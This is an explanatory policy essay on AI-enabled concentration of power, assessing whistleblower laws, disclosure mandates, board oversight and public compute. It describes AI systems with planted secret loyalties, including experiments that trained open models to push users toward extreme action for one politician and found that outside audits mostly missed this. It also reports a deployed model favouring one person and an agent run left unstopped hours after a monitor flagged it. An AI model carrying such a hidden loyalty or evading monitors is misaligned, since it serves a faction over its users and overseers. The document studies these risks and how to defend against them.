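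Hadshar accepts much of this but adds some doubts. AI that improves AI may produce only a small burst of progress, which would let rivals catch up. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. Her profile cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance to the automation of all occupations by 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that nobody should plan around either date.

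The AI Now Institute objects that people who predict AI doom and people who predict an AI utopia both treat society as a passive witness to technology. By the institute's reasoning, an account in which growth rates determine who rules leaves out the political choices that allowed a company to grow so large.

The evidence on hidden loyalties is stronger than it was in 2025, though still limited. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed this behaviour, so it was not well hidden, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person.

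### Revealing, stopping and dispersing

A measure can work against an attempt to seize power by revealing it, giving somebody the authority to stop it, or dispersing capabilities so that nobody has enough to succeed. Each of the first two does little alone, because somebody must both know about the attempt and be able to stop it. Dispersal requires neither, but it may also spread dangerous capabilities.

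Nobody has yet used any of the four measures against an attempt on this scale, so the table entries are judgements about how each would probably work, based on the terms of the laws and agreements.

| | A company's lead becomes permanent | Insiders seize control | A government escapes its checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restructuring agreements | Almost no effect | Might stop it at one company | Almost no effect |
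| Whistleblower protections | Reveal a little | Reveal it, if enough people know | Reveal it, if the report reaches somebody independent |
| Transparency mandates | Reveal part of the lead | Reveal little | Reveal almost nothing |
| Public compute | Disperses a little | Helps researchers learn to detect hidden loyalties | Depends on who controls the machines |

### Can overlapping boards restrain executives?

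Only one of the four measures, the restructuring agreements, gives anyone direct power to stop a company's model. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the OpenAI Foundation's board can dismiss the directors of the business.

However, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit on the Foundation's board without also sitting on the business's. To remove a director of the business, they would need six of the Foundation's eleven votes, so four of the other nine directors would have to join them. Those nine get much of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. They might still act against a chief executive who was plainly planning a coup, but board papers are unlikely to make such a plan obvious.

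The best available evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Employees could force his return by threatening to leave, because the company could not run without them. If AI systems did most of the employees' work, this threat would matter less, and a board might find it easier to remove a chief executive, provided the AI systems obeyed the board. If they obeyed the chief executive, the board would have no leverage left.

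Another difficulty is that people can be slow to intervene. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours. Staff were on duty at the time, and a committee of part-time directors would take longer.

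The agreements do little about the other two routes. Ending the profit caps removed one way of sharing the gains if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, although the small board of a charity with a claim on trillions of dollars would also have had a great deal of power. As for governments, the agreements give two state attorneys general regular information about OpenAI but no clear say in what it sells to the Pentagon.

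### Who receives the report when the government is the danger?

Whistleblower protection is probably the most useful of the four measures against a plot by insiders, because a secret loyalty is designed to be hidden from everyone except the people who planted it. The protection's usefulness depends on how many such people there are.

Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, and that legal protection raises this to 10%. Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports rises from 64% to 88%. If three people know, it rises from 14% to 27%, so the smaller group will probably keep its secret even with protection in place. Since AI would allow a plot to shrink from 20 people to three, whistleblower laws may work better in the next few years than later.

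Suppose an engineer at a military contractor discovers that a model obeys one senior official even when an order is illegal. The federal bill, S. 1792, would probably cover this as a danger to national security. But the official may work for the president, as do the US Attorney General and the heads of most agencies that could receive the report. The engineer could still go to any of the hundreds of members of Congress, from either party, though secrecy rules may limit what the engineer can tell them.

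If the company fired the engineer, the complaint would go first to the Department of Labor, which also answers to the president. The engineer might have to wait 180 days before going to court, which is tolerable in a dispute about lost wages but very long if the model is already in use.

California's attorney general is an independent recipient for employees' reports, since voters elect him and the president cannot dismiss him. According to PolicyRisk, the state can also pass reports on to the Legislature and the Governor, so no single official could bury one. But the catastrophic risk that SB 53 describes as a model evading its developer's control would not include a model that obeys the chief executive. An engineer who reported a plan to overthrow the government with such a model might therefore have no protection under that clause, unless the plan involved another listed risk or broke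 another law.

If a government controlled the agencies and had intimidated Congress, the engineer might be able to report only to the press, and neither American law would protect that disclosure. Protecting disclosures to the press as a last resort, as the European Union does, would require only a small change to the text and would have a large effect in this case.

Whistleblowers have less to reveal about a company that is simply outcompeting its rivals. They could expose price-fixing or a hidden agreement with a rival, but a company can become dominant by legal means that everybody can see.

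### Does disclosure reach models that only the company uses?

A company that wanted to seize power would have good reason to keep its best model to itself. SB 53 partly covers such models through companies' safety frameworks and the confidential summaries they send to the state.

These duties concern what a model might do to its developer or the public. They do not require a company to reveal whom a model serves, how much of the company's work AI now does, or which executives can change the model's instructions. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and using their own measures. Anthropic, for example, published an estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Such figures would help outsiders see whether one company was about to pull ahead, but no law requires Anthropic's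 rivals to publish comparable ones.

Pistillo and colleagues want the federal government to set a standard for this. Companies would list the decisions that only humans may make, such as starting a large training run, and report every time an AI agent made one. They would also plant deliberate flaws in the agents' work and measure how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

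Such a standard would reveal a company that had lost control of its research to its own AI systems. It would help less against executives who were firmly in control and had bad intentions, because they would approve the report themselves. Outside checks would be needed, and voluntary ones have been weak. Pistillo and colleagues write that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and the plan to verify how much computing power the assessed company used for safety was dropped partway through.

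Disclosure laws reveal even less about governments. SB 53 applies to developers, so it does not require an agency that buys a model to say what the model is for. Hadshar suggests requiring companies to publish their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. This would expose an instruction to obey one official above the law if the specification contained it. Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny can deal with a model's open loyalties, but that secret loyalties are designed to avoid it.

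### Does public compute disperse power or give it to the state?

Public computing programmes are currently too small to do much to prevent extreme concentration of power or to enable it. A government that wanted to abuse AI would gain little by taking over a university cluster, because it could buy far more computing power from a contractor.

If a public cluster grew large enough to compete with Google, it would also have the capacity to run surveillance on a national scale. It would reduce the power of companies, but if a single ministry could decide who used it and read what they did on it, that ministry would gain much of the power the companies lost.

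Ownership therefore matters less than who can give orders. New York's Empire AI belongs to a consortium of research institutions, so a governor would find it harder to redirect than a cluster inside a state agency. California has not yet designed CalCompute, so the state could still choose safeguards such as giving universities control of the machines, writing the rules for allocating computing time into law, and reserving some capacity for legislators, courts and auditors.

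Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. This would disperse power among governments as well as companies, and an American president could not easily seize a data centre in Bristol. However, most of the chips would still come from Nvidia, so the US government could block future shipments.

For now, public computing resources are most useful against hidden loyalties in AI models. Researchers can plant a hidden loyalty in a small open model and practise finding it with very little computing power.

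### Audits for hidden loyalties

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open model, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician. They trained the models to do this only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations. They almost never did so for a different politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

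The researchers then audited the models from the outside, by asking questions and examining the answers. Five techniques, each tried 30 times per model, found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model served. Even auditors who knew what triggered the behaviour failed without the politician's name. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on the middle-sized model, and most did worse.

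Banerjee sees reason for optimism because there are few plausible names to test. By his estimate, about 25 leaders of governments and AI companies deserve the closest attention, and including every insider with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. If each question had a 17% chance of exposing the loyalty, 20 questions per name would catch it about 98% of the time, so an auditor could test 25 names with 500 questions. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that the 17% rate holds. The rate fell to between 0% and 3% when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training examples with many more harmless ones.

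Searching the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of the data and picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, although its accuracy declined as their share fell. An auditor would need access to the company's training data to do this, and California only requires developers to publish a summary of theirs. The experiment is good evidence that auditors who only question a model can miss a loyalty. It covers small models with one kind of loyalty, so it is weaker evidence of how well a frontier company's own auditors would do with full access.

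Models from competing companies could also be used to check one another. Banerjee points out that one plotter is unlikely to have compromised several companies, so the advice of a model with a hidden loyalty should differ from that of its rivals. He thinks this would fail if one company pulled far ahead, which he considers more likely than not. In Hadshar's story about the company Apex, the less advanced models could not detect how Apex's systems were furthering its interests. Audits for hidden loyalties may therefore also depend on preventing economic dominance.

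### Other stronger proposals

Structural separation, such as the Open Markets Institute's plan to split cloud businesses from the largest platforms, would address that dominance by dispersing ownership and giving smaller developers a fairer chance. It would not eliminate a technical lead, because a developer with much better models could outbid everyone else for the separated cloud companies' chips. Banerjee adds that using antitrust law against a company that wins purely on merit goes against its spirit. Congress would probably need to regulate such a company for its power alone, as it might regulate a utility.

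A draft bill from a group of senators would let the federal government block an AI model's release and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Other bills would give emergency powers to the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security. The government could use any of these powers to stop a reckless company or a plot inside one. But the president appoints both secretaries, and an administration could use the same powers to threaten a company that refused to help with illegal surveillance. Overriding state laws could also remove California's attorney general as a separate check. Hadshar lists this trade-off as one way efforts against concentrated power can backfire.

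Congress could reduce that danger by limiting what the government may do with AI. It could forbid military systems that obey a person over the law, and require that models refuse clearly illegal orders. Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, but the Pentagon turned to another supplier. A statute would bind the government whichever company it bought from. Elected legislators would write it, which addresses the reasonable objection that a private company should not decide how a country defends itself. A government that ignores other laws might ignore this one too, so the limits would work best if engineers built them into the systems.

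Shared control goes further by requiring several institutions to approve the use of a decisive system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress, the courts and the president each hold a key to the instructions of a military AI system, and that each has a 10% chance of being controlled by somebody who would abuse it. If the president's key is enough on its own, the risk is 10%. If any two of the three keys are needed, the risk falls to 2.8%. The benefit shrinks if one party controls all three institutions. Getting two approvals also takes longer than getting one, and generals will raise this objection.

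In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns against a cruder form of control, in which a few companies restrict access in the name of safety and so decide who may work on the most advanced AI. As a compromise, Hadshar proposes sharing capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This would help with all three routes, since a legislature with AI as good as the president's could check the president's claims. Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities were safe to share, and the companies know the most about that.

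### Preparation or false assurance?

None of the four measures would be enough on its own, but supporters can reply that none was meant to be. A modest law defines terms, sets up an office to receive reports and lets officials learn what to ask. A stronger law can build on this. For instance, the FRONTIER Act in Congress would add independent audits to the kinds of disclosure that California already requires, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes.

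The opposite worry is that a weak law makes people think AI companies are being properly supervised. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised SB 53 for lacking any systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises. A company could follow the law, publish a respectable framework and still be training a model to serve its chief executive. Its customers might be less suspicious than if there were no framework.

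California's record favours the supporters so far. Legislators did not lose interest after SB 53, and the state has since moved towards independent checks and binding standards. The attack on Hugging Face probably had a lot to do with that, so nobody can tell whether the modest law would have led to stronger ones without it. Congress provides little evidence either way. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, but satisfaction with an earlier modest law can't explain the delay, because Congress hadn't passed one.

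False assurance would do the most harm if a weak national law also stopped states from passing stronger ones. California could correct SB 53's gaps after one bad summer because no federal law prevented it, but under such a law the same gaps would remain until Congress acted.

Whether these measures would work also depends heavily on timing. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. California has been passing about one round of important AI laws a year. If the companies are right, the state has time for one or two more rounds before a small group could do without most of its employees. If this happens a decade later than the companies expect, there is time to find out which audits work before they are needed.
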